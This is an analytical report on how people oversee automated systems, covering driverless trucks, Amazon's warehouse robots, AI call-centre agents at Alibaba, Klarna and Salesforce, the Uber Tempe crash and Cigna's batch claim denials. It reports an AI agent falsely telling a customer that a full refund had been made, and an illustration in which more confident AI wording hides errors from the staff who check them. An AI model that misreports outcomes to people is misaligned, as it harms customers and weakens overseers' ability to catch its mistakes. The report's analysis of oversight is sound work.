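The Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union in the United States, want the law to require a trained human operator in heavy automated trucks. They argue that a failure in a vehicle of up to 80,000 pounds can kill many people and that someone on board could respond to it. They also want to protect drivers' jobs. California's legislature passed bills requiring this in 2023 and 2024, but the governor vetoed both. In 2026 the state began allowing tests of heavy driverless trucks. By August, Aurora and Kodiak had test permits and the Teamsters had sued the state's Department of Motor Vehicles over the new rules, according to *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026).

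*Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?* (Fong, 2026) argues more broadly, from the labour side, that safe roads depend on regulation and public investment, and that companies are wrong to treat safety as a contest between software and human drivers. Crashes involving trucks kill more than 5,000 people a year in the United States, and Fong blames many small carriers for breaking basic safety rules. The death toll supports stricter enforcement more directly than it supports keeping an operator in an automated truck, and driverless truck companies cite the dangers of human driving as a reason to replace the driver.

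Aurora answers the demand for a human on board by citing its testing and its driving record. Urmson cites nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests. Such tests can cover many known hazards, but they are weaker evidence about situations nobody thought to include. By January 2026, Aurora's trucks had driven 250,000 miles without a collision that the company attributed to its software. The total had reached 440,000 miles by June, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026).

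A record of 250,000 miles without such a collision is encouraging but short. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate could still be as high as one collision per 83,000 miles. Fatal truck crashes are far rarer, roughly one in tens of millions of miles, so the record cannot yet show whether Aurora's trucks kill fewer people than human drivers do. Aurora itself also decided which collisions to attribute to the software.

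Waymo, which has much more data, reported 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas over its first 127 million driverless miles. This is strong evidence that a vehicle can be safe without anyone at the wheel, but it comes from cars, mostly in cities, and a loaded truck at highway speed takes much longer to stop.

None of these figures measures what an operator on board would add. A mandate might produce an alert driver who prevents the rare crash that the software would have caused, or another observer who watches an empty road for 11 hours and reacts too late. Aurora and its competitors could help settle this with data from the routes where safety operators still ride. They could publish whether each takeover by an operator prevented a crash, and whether the operator had noticed each near miss.

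A mandate would add the operator's wage and also subject the operator to limits on driving time, so the truck would have to stop when the operator does or carry a second one. Aurora expects driverless trucks to cut the time from Fort Worth to Phoenix roughly in half, mainly because they don't need to stop for rest. A bill before Congress would override state laws on driverless trucks and create a national framework, which could end the dispute in California before anyone has measured what the operator contributes.

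## What people do in robotic warehouses

People in robotic warehouses work much closer to the machines than most people who work with driverless trucks. They can see a stuck parcel or a stalled robot and can often fix it themselves. They see much less of the software that assigns the work and sets its pace.

Amazon is the best-documented case. The company says it deployed its millionth robot in mid-2025 and runs robots at more than 300 sites. It also employs about 1.5 million people, according to Wilkins's *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* (2026). Most of the robots only carry things. Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), which draws on an interview with an Amazon Robotics vice president, reports that only a few thousand are arms that can pick up a product or a parcel.

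### From delivery to dispatch

Amazon keeps much of its stock in pods, fabric shelving units about 2.5 metres tall. Each pod is divided into bins that hold a mixture of products. When a customer orders something, a low, flat robot called Hercules drives under the right pod, lifts it and carries it to a workstation. A person there finds the product and puts it in a container for packing. Before Amazon had these robots, workers walked the aisles to find products.

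BTW Media's *Amazon Robotics at one million machines* describes how an order moves through the rest of the warehouse. The table adds the work that people typically still do at each stage.

| Stage | What robots do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Storing | Vulcan pushes stored items aside and inserts new ones | Identify deliveries, correct wrong labels, store awkward items |
| Moving stock | Hercules carries pods | Retrieve fallen items, recover broken robots |
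| Picking | Another version of Vulcan takes items from high and low bins | Pick from the middle bins, and anything the robot rejects |
| Sorting | Robin lifts parcels off a conveyor; Cardinal stacks them in carts | Clear jams, repack damaged parcels |
| Dispatch | Proteus moves carts to the loading dock | Load trailers |

Amazon says that robots help complete 75 percent of its orders. That figure includes orders for which a robot only brought the pod and a person did everything else, so it does not measure how much of the work Amazon has automated.

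### Fewer hires and more technicians

Amazon expects to more than double its number of robot arms in 2026 and to expand its use of Vulcan in 2027, according to Huxiu. However, it announced Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, in October 2025 and had stopped using it by February 2026, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025).

Amazon reportedly plans to automate more work than its current robots do. Fortune's *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (2025) describes internal documents seen by the New York Times. The documents suggested that robots would let Amazon avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, equivalent to about 13 percent of its workforce there, and save about 30 cents on each item. Amazon could avoid these hires without mass layoffs by handling many more orders with the same number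 of staff, in which case total warehouse employment would level off.

Some of the remaining work is technical. *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that automation has brought more monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting to an Amazon warehouse in Tracy, California. A senior manager there told a reporter that the long-term effect on jobs was uncertain (IBTimes UK, *'Who Knows?'*, 2026).

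Amazon says its newest type of warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, needs 30 percent more people in reliability, maintenance and engineering, according to Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*. That is a large percentage increase, but it applies to a small group of workers. If 200 of a warehouse's 2,500 employees did this work, a 30 percent increase would add 60 jobs.

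### One failed pick

*Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes what happens when a robotic arm cannot pick an item. They tested the picking version of Vulcan on real orders in one Amazon warehouse for about six hours each weekday from October 2024 to March 2025.

Suppose a customer orders a book. Software first uses a recent photograph of the bin to assess whether the picking robot can identify and reach the book. If so, a mobile robot brings the pod to the picking robot's station. One arm pulls back the elastic bands that hold the stock in place, and another looks for a flat surface to grip with its suction cup. If only the narrow spine faces outward, the picking robot may find no safe grip. If it finds none, it cancels the attempt and reports the failure to the warehouse software, which gives the order to a person at an ordinary station. A mobile robot takes the pod there,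 and the person picks out the book.

The person who resolves this exception probably learns almost nothing about the robot. Park and colleagues do not describe telling workers that the robot had failed, or asking them why, so the book may look like any other order. The engineers learned much more, because from December 2024 they examined and labelled every attempt by hand. They recorded these results for January to March 2025:

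| Result | Orders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robot picked the item | 4,690 | 71.5% |
| Robot found no safe way to pick it | 1,246 | 19.0% |
| Robot tried to pick it and failed | 467 | 7.1% |
| Robot could not open the elastic bands | 117 | 1.8% |
| System fault | 41 | 0.6% |

The headline success rate of 91 percent counts only the 5,157 orders for which the robot tried to pick the item.

The photograph check greatly reduced wasted trips. Without it, the robot had been unable to plan a pick for more than 60 percent of the orders it received. But the check doesn't reduce the work left for people, who still have to pick whatever it rejects. Park and colleagues say their system can handle up to 80 percent of orders. If the software sent the robot 80 of every 100 orders and it completed 71.5 percent of those, people would still pick about 43, including most of the awkward ones. That makes the job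 harder without requiring rare expertise, so by Autor and Thompson's reasoning it need not pay more.

The job could shrink as the robot improves. Park and colleagues plan to send it more difficult items over time, and they have begun to recreate its failures in simulation for training. Amazon has already used ordinary warehouse work to train Robin. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on more than 394,000 of Robin's picks to predict which parcel it could lift most reliably. In a test with about 1.16 million picks per method, 93.7 percent of picks succeeded with the model and 92.3 percent with the best simple rule, so the model led to about 19 percent fewer failures.

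In both cases, the training data came mainly from the robot's own attempts rather than from the person who finished the job. A remote operator who clicked on the right place to grip would teach the robot more directly, because engineers could use each click as a correct answer in training. That operator would be helping to automate their own job, starting with the most common problems.

### Errors that the robot does not report

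A robot that finds no safe grip passes the order on, but it makes other errors without detecting them. In 5,157 attempts, Park and colleagues counted 121 cases in which the robot pulled out more than one item and 16, about three in a thousand, in which it took the wrong one. Some wrong picks happened because two products in the same bin had nearly identical packaging, such as black and white earbuds. The researchers could count these errors because people reviewed every attempt. In normal service, a later identity check or an attentive packer might catch a wrong item. Otherwise, the customer would discover it.

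Picking several items at once can be a more serious error than failing to grip one. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) explains that the robot can try again when an undamaged item is left in its container, whereas a multiple pick causes further errors downstream. Software cannot yet reliably replace a person checking for these errors. In a test on images from Amazon's robots, a basic detector found only 34 percent of multiple picks while wrongly flagging 5 percent of correct ones, according to BTW Media.

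Storing errors can cause problems far from where they happened. For *Stow* (2025), human observers labelled 100,000 attempts by Amazon's storing robot. In some attempts, the robot left an item hanging out of its bin or an elastic band partly open, which may cause trouble only when another robot moves the pod.

If an item falls, a floor worker has to retrieve it. An employee quoted by Amazon describes activating an access path with a special vest, walking out to the item and entering it back into the system. Robots stop if they come too close to the vest. The worker can easily see the fallen item but has little chance of finding out why it fell, because a robot or a colleague may have stored it badly hours earlier. Unless someone traces the item's history, the fault will continue and the worker will keep picking up items.

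Clearing the floor also disrupts other people's work. BTW Media describes a 2019 MIT project with Amazon Robotics on spills, fallen products and broken robots. To enter safely, staff sometimes had to close an area much larger than the obstruction. This could block busy routes and leave people at workstations with nothing to do.

### Robots, pace and injuries

Robots remove some dangerous work, but they can also make the remaining work faster and more repetitive. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) tested both effects using 2016–2020 annual injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses. Robots were associated with 40 percent fewer severe injuries and 77 percent more non-severe ones. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, caused people to miss work. Non-severe injuries, such as strains, often led to lighter duties but no missed work (George Mason University,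 *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*, 2025).

At those rates, total injuries would rise unless severe injuries were almost twice as common as non-severe ones before the robots arrived. Burtch and colleagues attribute the increase in non-severe injuries at least partly to a faster pace. But the study is observational, and Amazon chose which warehouses received robots. The study also ended before Amazon introduced Vulcan, which is meant to save people from climbing ladders and bending to the lowest bins.

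Another comparison appears to contradict the fall in severe injuries. OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites a union coalition's finding of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, over 54 percent more than at its other sites. Both findings could be right if the coalition counted injuries that led to lighter duties as serious. The robotic sites may also have differed in other ways, such as order volume.

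Amazon calls the coalition's findings flawed and outdated, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026). The company says its worldwide rate of recorded incidents has fallen by 43 percent since 2019, and its rate of injuries that cause missed work by 70 percent. These figures cover all of Amazon's sites, so they do not isolate the effect of robots. But the larger fall in injuries that cause missed work fits the shift towards milder injuries that Burtch and colleagues found.

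In the coalition's survey, workers linked robots with a faster pace and a higher risk of injury. Workers can feel that the pace is too fast, but they cannot see how the software sets it or whether people at other stations are getting hurt. A single strain looks like bad luck or poor technique. The pattern became clear only after workers had been hurt, from five years of records across many warehouses.

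### Stopping work under a quota

Whether workers can intervene depends on the kind of failure:

| Failure | Who can notice it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Robot cannot grip an item | The robot's own software | Pass the order to a person |
| Fallen item or broken robot | Floor staff | Close the area and clear it |
| Robot moves dangerously close | The person beside it | Use a stop button if there is one, or rely on the vest |
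| Wrong item picked | The packer or the customer | Correct that order |
| Pace that causes injuries | Workers, in part; safety staff, from records | Workers can complain; managers can change the pace |
| Software wrongly flags someone as slow | That person, often afterwards | Ask a supervisor to reconsider |

A quota can make workers reluctant to stop, even when they have the power to. People storing goods on the same floor as Amazon's robot averaged 243 items an hour, according to BTW Media. If a warehouse made that the quota, someone who stopped for five minutes to deal with a badly stored item would have to work 9 percent faster for the rest of the hour to catch up. If the stop also closed part of the floor, colleagues at other stations could miss their targets too.

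Few people would hesitate to stop a robot that was about to hit someone. A quota is more likely to discourage people from stopping one in doubtful cases, such as when an elastic band looks slightly loose, where a closer look could reveal a silent failure. An employer could reduce the pressure by not counting time spent on a reported problem.

Toyota's car factories are known for the opposite approach. A worker who notices a defect pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. If they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation, the line stops. The company expects workers to pull the cord, since a loose part is much cheaper to fix before other parts cover it.

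Warehouses have less reason to stop for a single mistake, because sending a customer the wrong earbuds costs little compared with idling dozens of workstations. Stopping is much easier to justify when the same robot keeps leaving bands open, but a worker who sees only one of its pods may not recognise the pattern. Workers would therefore need a quick way to report small faults, and someone would have to compare the reports.

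A stop button does not protect workers from errors by the software that manages them. If congestion on the floor delays the pods, for example, the software may flag a picker as slow. The picker knows the station was empty but cannot correct the record. A supervisor may have the authority to cancel the warning, but would need to check when the pods arrived to know whether the flag was justified.

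## What people do in call centres that use AI agents

Unlike most warehouse workers, call-centre staff talk to the people affected by a mistake and can learn about it from them. How much they hear depends on what the AI does. Some tools suggest replies to staff, who still conduct the conversation. Others, which the industry calls AI agents, answer customers alone, and staff join when something goes wrong.

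### Suggestions that staff can ignore

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, at a large American software company. Between late 2020 and early 2021, 1,636 of them received a tool that read each customer chat and suggested replies. Only two trainers ran the introductory sessions, so members of the same team started at different times. This let the researchers compare workers who had the tool with those still waiting for it.

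Workers with the tool resolved about 2.3 problems an hour instead of 2.0, an increase of 15 percent. Those in their first month gained the most (0.7 more an hour), and those with over a year's experience gained nothing. Workers with two months' experience and the tool did at least as well as workers with more than six months' experience without it. The most skilled fifth became no more productive, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Managers chose when each worker started using the tool, which could have biased the comparison, but a pilot with 22 randomly chosen workers gave similar results.

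Outages showed what workers had learned from the tool. Without it, those who had used it for only a month were little faster than before they got it. Those who had used it for three months handled chats faster, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely from the start. Budzyń's team found the opposite among Polish endoscopists, though the call-centre estimates are noisy. These estimates also measure speed, so they don't show whether workers had become better at recognising a wrong suggestion.

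On average, workers followed 38 percent of the suggestions. This is weak evidence of healthy scepticism, because the rate rose over time. It rose just as fast among the most skilled workers, whose work had declined in quality. They may have found the suggestions useful, or they may have stopped making the effort to write something better.

Evidence from the Chinese company Alibaba suggests that workers who ignore most AI suggestions are not necessarily good at picking out the wrong ones. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, analysed a 2024 experiment with 5,940 new workers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. The AI suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. The researchers compared its diagnosis with the category the worker recorded at the end of the chat.

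| Workers, by earlier customer ratings | Used the suggestion when the categories matched | Used it when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.4% | 37.0% |
| Highest fifth | 19.7% | 15.5% |

If workers reliably spotted wrong diagnoses, the last column would be close to zero. Some mismatched suggestions may still have been usable, especially after editing, but the small gaps suggest that workers mostly decided whether to use the tool at all, rather than whether to trust a particular suggestion.

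Access to the tool raised the average customer rating slightly, by 0.04 points out of five, but did not change how many customers came back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues point out that the tool gave workers no new powers, so they could explain a refusal more smoothly but still had to refuse. The highest-rated workers again got worse. Their ratings fell by 0.28 points and slightly more of their customers came back, perhaps because these workers switched between chats more often and kept customers waiting.

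### How a chat reaches a person

In August 2024 Alibaba tested an AI agent that answered Taobao customers by itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 302 randomly chosen workers who supervised the agent and 345 who handled every chat themselves.

Software first selected the requests that were routine enough for the AI, which were fewer than one in ten. The AI then asked questions and followed a scripted procedure while two other programs monitored the chat. One looked for requests that had moved beyond what the AI could do, and the other looked for signs of frustration or doubt. Either program could hand the chat to the worker assigned to it. Workers could also step in unprompted, but they were usually busy with other customers because they had about three chats open at once.

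In one chat, a customer was refunded only 598 of the 653 yuan they had paid. The AI apologised, then sent a scripted reply that the refund had gone through and there was no problem with it. The customer objected. A worker took over, asked for the order number, found that the refund request had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest.

Workers take over in the same chat and can look up the conversation and the customer's orders. The transcript shows what the AI said but not which fact it got wrong, so they have to find the error themselves. They then follow the same standard procedures as the AI, and for some solutions they need approval from the seller or from another system. The worker in this case could correct a refund that was too small under the rules, but a worker who thinks a rule itself is unfair can do little more than apologise.

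Wang and colleagues compared the AI's chats with similar ones that people had handled from the start:

| Who triggered the takeover | Share of the AI's chats | Customers returning within seven days | Rating out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, because the request was beyond the AI | 44.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software, because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | Up 6.0 points | Down 0.93 |
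| The worker | 12.3% | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| Nobody | 35.0% | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

People therefore took over chats successfully when the AI just lacked the ability to help, although these chats took about a fifth longer than if a person had handled them throughout. The second row probably exaggerates how badly chats go once a customer is angry, because it includes only AI chats in which the customer later became frustrated. Wang and colleagues matched these to chats with a person on features such as the topic and the customer's first message, but many of the matched customers presumably stayed calm. The comparison should instead favour the AI in the last row, because chats that trigger no takeover should be the easy ones, yet customers still rated them much lower than similar chats with a person.

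### Frustrated customers and tired staff

Workers contributed less to chats that the software passed to them because the customer was frustrated than to those it passed on because the AI couldn't handle the request. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over from the AI, compared with 10.0, and a language model that scored the transcripts rated them proactive in 44 percent of cases, compared with 57 percent. They showed about as much empathy in both kinds of chat. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers give up when a conversation seems beyond saving. Takeovers prompted by frustration also came later, so there may have been less left to say.

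Pay may have discouraged workers from stepping in earlier. They earned the same for an AI chat whether or not they had to take it over, and the quality bonus seems to have applied only to chats they handled alone. A worker who noticed a customer becoming annoyed could spend several minutes preventing an argument for no extra pay.

The two kinds of AI appear to affect the emotional load of the job in opposite ways. When the software company's staff received suggested replies, customers became more polite and asked for a manager less often, and fewer new workers quit. An AI agent instead takes away the easy conversations. Whitehead reports that AI is leaving South African call-centre staff with harder problems that take longer (*AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer*, 2026). Wang and colleagues warn that people who only took over failed AI chats would deal with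 frustrated customers all day, and might burn out and lose their skills.

These studies cover annoyed shoppers and business owners, not people in real distress. Someone who is recently bereaved or cannot pay for heating may sound quiet and confused, and software designed to detect frustration could easily miss their distress. A human agent might notice the caller's hesitation and ask another question. That is a plausible reason to keep human agents on such calls, but the experiments did not test it.

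Companies disagree about what customers want. The newspaper Al-Ittihad (2026) reported that Centrica, which owns British Gas, cut 1,300 call-centre jobs in July 2026 and said its customers preferred AI. A company cutting jobs has a reason to say so, and customers may choose a chatbot only because the phone queue is long. In Alibaba's experiment, ratings for routine requests fell by 0.41 points when the AI answered first, while the change in repeat contacts was small enough to be due to chance. Customers seem to have preferred dealing with a person, even when the result was much the same. But customers rated only 17 percent of chats, and nobody asked them whether they would wait longer for a person.

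### What the customer knows

In the refund case, the company's records showed a completed refund, and only the customer knew that money was missing. Care work therefore provides evidence about failures as well as a service. The child-welfare hotline staff who recognised wrong risk scores had probably also learned something from callers. But the customer, not the Alibaba worker, noticed the mistake first. The worker took the objection seriously and had the power to act on it.

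When call centre staff rely on customers to object to an AI agent's mistakes, they see only the mistakes that customers raise. Some customers believe a wrong answer, as an Air Canada passenger did when a chatbot misdescribed the airline's refund policy. Others suspect a mistake but give up before reaching staff.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an AI agent answers 10,000 customers and gives 500 of them a wrong answer without flagging it. Another 800 customers ask for a person even though the AI's answer was right. In the last column, the company has rewritten the AI's replies to sound more confident, and the AI makes as many mistakes as before.

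| | Original wording | More confident wording |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 500 | 500 |
| Customer objects and reaches a person | 200 | 100 |
| Customer believes the answer | 200 | 300 |
| Customer has doubts but gives up | 100 | 100 |
| Errors that staff correct (90% of those they see) | 180 | 90 |
| Added detection | 36% | 18% |
| Conversations that end without a person | 90% | 91% |

In both columns, staff correct nine out of ten errors that reach them, so the system seems to them to work well. After the change they see half as many mistakes, and a manager could reasonably conclude that the AI had improved. The share of conversations that end without a person also rises slightly, which many companies would count as success even though 90 more customers are left with a wrong answer.

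Counting repeat contacts helps detect mistakes that some customers discover later. Alibaba counted customers who returned within seven days, which would miss those who gave up and those who only noticed the mistake on a bank statement at the end of the month.

Staff who repeatedly hear about the same mistake need somewhere to report it. At the software company Salesforce, a former support worker now passes feedback from support staff to the people who develop the product. If enough customers complain about a fault, this gives staff a way to get it corrected for those who didn't complain as well.

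### Reviewing a sample of conversations

A company can avoid the selection problem by reviewing conversations at random, including those in which the customer seemed satisfied. In the invented example, a random sample of 200 of the 10,000 conversations would contain about ten wrong answers. If reviewers recognise seven of them, they catch only 1.4 percent of the AI's 500 errors. But from seven errors in 200 conversations, they can estimate a total of about 350, which is much closer to the true number than the 200 errors that customers reported.

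Random samples are less useful for finding rare mistakes. If the AI were wrong once in 1,000 conversations, a sample of 200 would contain no errors about 82 percent of the time. At the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, managers could review only a small fraction of their workers' chats. Managers often told workers to improve a poor figure, such as the length of their chats, without explaining how to diagnose problems better.

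AI can read every conversation, and Alibaba uses it for quality checks. Wang and colleagues had a language model score workers' messages for empathy, questions asked, quality of the solution and proactivity. On 500 chats, its scores matched those agreed by two trained people in 92 to 95 percent of cases. A second model gave similar scores, but both models came from Alibaba's Qwen family and could share the same weaknesses.

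High agreement on these measures doesn't show that AI can find wrong answers. The model gave its highest score to solutions that were specific and feasible, so a specific, confident and false statement could score well. The model sometimes disagreed with people because the transcript lacked context, such as a screenshot the customer had sent. A reviewer who saw only the AI's reply that the refund had gone through would have no reason to doubt it. A person or a program would have to compare the reply with the payment record to discover that the money was missing.

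The same limit applies to written notes. EconoTimes' *Virgin Media O2 Begins Gradual AI Voice Agent Rollout for Broadband Calls* (2026) reports that the British telecoms company began using an AI voice agent for some broadband faults in September 2026 and plans to assess it through call monitoring and customer feedback. The article also mentions call-centre workers who spend extra time correcting AI-written notes. They can do this because they were on the call, but a colleague who later reads an uncorrected note has nothing to compare it with.

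### Job cuts that lasted and job cuts that did not

Most companies have not yet cut support staff because of AI. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 21 percent of the 275 customer-service leaders surveyed by the research firm Gartner said they had cut staff because of AI, by an average of 16.7 percent. If the rest made no such cuts, the average cut across all the companies surveyed was about 3.5 percent.

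Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot. It reversed the decision the next month and told Information Age that it had been wrong to call the roles redundant. According to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*, the affected staff could stay, change jobs or leave. The same article reports that the bank had said the bot reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, but the Finance Sector Union said in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone.

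Both could be true if calls would have risen even faster without the bot. But the bank's own figure hardly supports the cut. At ten minutes a call, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, which is a week's work for about nine full-time staff. Even with a generous allowance for breaks and paperwork, that is far fewer than 45 people.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, only partly reversed its move to AI customer service. Its AI assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of the total. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality (Fortune, 2025). Klarna promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. To keep that promise, it tested a system in which remote workers log in when they want to work. It hoped these workers would eventually replace the few thousand people it employed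 through contractors (PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*).

Klarna was still not replacing most employees who left, however, and by early 2026 it estimated that its AI did the work of more than 850 full-time staff, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Customers can still reach a person, but that person may work irregular hours, which could make it harder to notice that the AI has been making the same mistake all week.

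Salesforce has kept its cuts to support staff. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that the company had reduced these staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 (Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*). By then its AI agent and its human staff had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with nearly identical satisfaction scores. Salesforce wrote in 2026 that it had moved hundreds of support engineers to other jobs and had not refilled other roles.

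Salesforce sells the AI agent that it uses, so it has an interest in presenting the change as a success. Its figures are also hard to interpret. Support cases fell by 8 percent in a year, according to Fortune (2026), while the number of support staff had fallen by 44 percent. The AI may have closed many cases that still counted towards the total, or the remaining staff may have had much more to do. The AI and the staff received matching satisfaction scores, but these do not show which explanation is right, because the two probably dealt with different problems. Salesforce also reported that the AI resolved 63 percent of 2.6 million conversations. That would leave about 960,000 unresolved, and the 1.6 million counted as resolved could include some in which the customer accepted a wrong answer.

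## Accidents, lawsuits and mock juries on who carries the blame

When a machine's mistake hurts someone, investigators, courts and journalists decide who should have stopped it, and they often blame the person who was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control over what an automated system did takes the blame, and the system escapes criticism.

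One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that this account left out the control room's design and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

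An operator can therefore be partly at fault and still be a moral crumple zone. That makes the idea hard to test, because most accidents involve some operator error and some bad design. It helps to separate how much the operator could have done to prevent the accident from how much blame they received.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed. The table is based on the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

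| Seconds before impact | Software and car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classification switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Software plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Software recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
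| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. They had added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. The alert came only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to be useful.

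Vasquez could still have seen Herzberg without an alert, because streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start responding in time to prevent the crash. If anything, that estimate looks cautious, because at the braking rate police measured there, the car could stop from 44 mph in about 70 feet, and it was 243 feet away when it came out of a bend onto the straight.

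Vasquez had spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. Records from streaming services showed that a television show was playing on her account throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said the show was playing on a personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at an Uber messaging program on a work phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). She was not watching the road in either account, but if her lawyers were right, her employer's messaging program contributed to her distraction.

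Vasquez had much more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, who acted on misleading instruments. She had a clear view, a working brake and three weeks of training in a programme that used motorised dummies to simulate people stepping into the road. But she had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The vigilance experiments explain why an operator might miss a pedestrian while facing the road. They are a weaker excuse for looking at a phone, although boredom may be why operators pick one up.

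Uber had removed safeguards that could have made such a crash less likely. It switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar interfered with each other and the brakes could have received conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber also removed the second employee from each car so that it could run more cars.

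Uber filmed its operators but rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, and dismissed nine of them. Managers therefore knew that the people they relied on for emergency braking sometimes looked at phones. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, and installed cameras that send an alert when an operator looks away for several seconds. These changes all seem to have been possible with technology available in 2017.

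Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the judge that with only one employee in the car, a crash like this had been a matter of time. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only". The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

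Elish is right about where the blame went, but "little control" poorly describes Vasquez's position. Vasquez, who had no say over the software, the brakes or the staffing, was the only person to face criminal charges. Uber also faced consequences, as it settled with Herzberg's family and lost its permission to test in Arizona. Vasquez probably deserved some of the blame, and Uber more than it received. A much clearer example of a moral crumple zone would be an operator who watched the road and still reacted too late, or one of Aurora's observers if a court blamed them for driving they had no role in.

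### Signing without opening the file

Vasquez could have seen the danger if she had looked, but doctors at the US health insurer Cigna reportedly signed decisions without any patient file in front of them. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported, from internal documents and interviews with former staff, that Cigna used a system called PxDx (for "procedure to diagnosis") to compare each claim with a list of the tests it accepted for each condition. Doctors then signed the resulting denials in batches.

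Over two months in 2022, Cigna doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that a batch of 50 took ten seconds. Nobody can check a medical decision that quickly, so if the figures are right, the doctors provided no meaningful oversight.

The signatures were also cheap. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A proper review by a doctor could easily have cost more than that, but bulk signing made it profitable to refuse such small claims.

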